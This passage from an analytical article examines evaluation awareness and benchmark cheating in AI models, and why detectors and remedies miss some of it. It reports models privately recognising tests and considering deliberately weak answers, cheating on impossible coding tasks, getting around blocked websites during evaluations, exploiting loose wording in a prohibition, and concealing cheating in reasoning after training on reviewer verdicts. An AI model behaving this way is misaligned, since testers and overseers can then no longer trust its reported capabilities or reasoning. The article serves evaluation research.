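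Anthropic raised this concern about its own results. Signs that a model had the goal of undermining human control had dropped sharply over several generations, which could mean better behavior or better recognition of tests. Anthropic favored the first explanation because the earlier cases involved many unrelated goals and didn't look like a single goal that a model would try to hide. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the goals of past models and doesn't measure how the new one behaves when it isn't being watched.

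Anthropic describes the effects observed so far as modest. In one case, a version of Sonnet 5 without the usual safety training recognized that a test of dangerous knowledge was probably a benchmark and considered giving a superficial answer, but then decided to try properly. A superficial answer would have caused the test to underestimate its ability.

### Why silence proves little

A model can recognize a test without saying so, and Anthropic believes Sonnet 4.6 probably did. *Section 4a* reports evidence from inside Mythos Preview that it also privately considered that it might be in a test, in about 29% of audit transcripts. It sometimes reasoned about how a grader would score its work without writing this down.

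If a transcript doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. Suppose a model suspects a test in 30 of 100 transcripts and mentions it in only six of them. Of the 94 transcripts that don't mention a test, the model still suspects one in 24. Finding no mention of a test therefore lowers the tester's estimate of the chance of suspicion only from 30% to 26%.

How often a model mentions being tested is also an imprecise guide. Evaluation awareness was about 30% higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, but *Section 4a* attributes this more to how the model phrased its refusals than to a change in its reasoning.

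If a developer trained a model not to mention tests, its silence about them would be even less informative. Anthropic says it didn't reward Sonnet 4.6 in training based on the content of its reasoning. That avoids the most direct way of teaching a model to hide what it thinks, though it doesn't guarantee that the model writes everything down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's awareness of being tested, partly because readers of its reasoning can't see thoughts it didn't write down.

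### Remedies and their limits

Reading the transcripts is the most general remedy, and can reveal behavior that no one designed a test for. AISI had a model review each record, and checked the model's accuracy against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. NIST also had people confirm each successful cheat its tool reported. Confirming reports removes false alarms but doesn't find unreported cases, so both organizations warn that their tools may have missed some cheating. The BrowseComp corrections show that detectors do miss cases, since Anthropic's first detector had passed every answer that its second one flagged.

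The reviewer may also be biased. Sonnet 4.6 judged a transcript more leniently when Anthropic told it that a Claude model had written the transcript, in three of four versions of the test. Training a model on the reviewer's verdicts may also teach it to hide its cheating. Vaid cites research in which models trained this way kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

Keeping tasks private protects against leaked answers, but not against a weak grader. An agent can still get credit for a file with the right name and the wrong contents if the grader accepts it. Outsiders are also less likely to notice the flaw, because they can't inspect the task.

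Rerunning questions with the leaks blocked gives a fairer score than marking the answers wrong. This works only for leaks the tester knows about, and only if the agent respects the block. Anthropic's monitoring found rare attempts by Sonnet 5 to get around restrictions on certain websites during evaluations, and some of them succeeded. A tester therefore has to check network records as well as the list of blocked sites.

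An explicit prohibition is the easiest remedy for a user and clearly helps, but how much it helps depends on the wording. Opus 4.5 stopped using its loophole once the policy covered every route, whereas Sonnet 5 was told not to make "arbitrary" use of a certain command, interpreted the word as leaving some leeway, and used the command anyway. Prohibitions also change what a test measures, because a rate obtained with the instruction applies to users who include it, and most users won't prohibit a workaround they haven't imagined. Testers should publish the rates with and without the instruction.

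Impossible tasks make cheating easy to detect, but the cheating rates on them don't apply to ordinary work. Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 40% of impossible coding tasks and on none of the possible ones that gave it an opportunity to cheat. Real projects also contain impossible requests and faulty tests, but nobody knows how many. The setup may also look artificial to the model, since few real computers have a blocked login next to someone else's unguarded credentials.

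Warning that a test may be faulty can also reduce copying. When Vaid added a note admitting the fault, copying by GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 61% to 32%. A company can add such a note only for faults it has already found.

Tests modeled on real use address evaluation awareness most directly. By one of Anthropic's two measures, Sonnet 5 couldn't distinguish tests built from real sessions from the sessions themselves. But those sessions came from programming inside Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about office work on a screen. Some of the most serious situations haven't happened yet, so there are no real transcripts of them to copy. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, questions whether Anthropic's reliance on internal trials and realistic test environments to offset that model's high awareness counts as mitigation. It is probably better described as more accurate measurement,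 which leaves the model just as able to recognize other tests.

A realistic test of a team of agents also has to include other agents' work, even the bad examples. Luna would have looked fairly trustworthy if Vaid had tested it only on its own.
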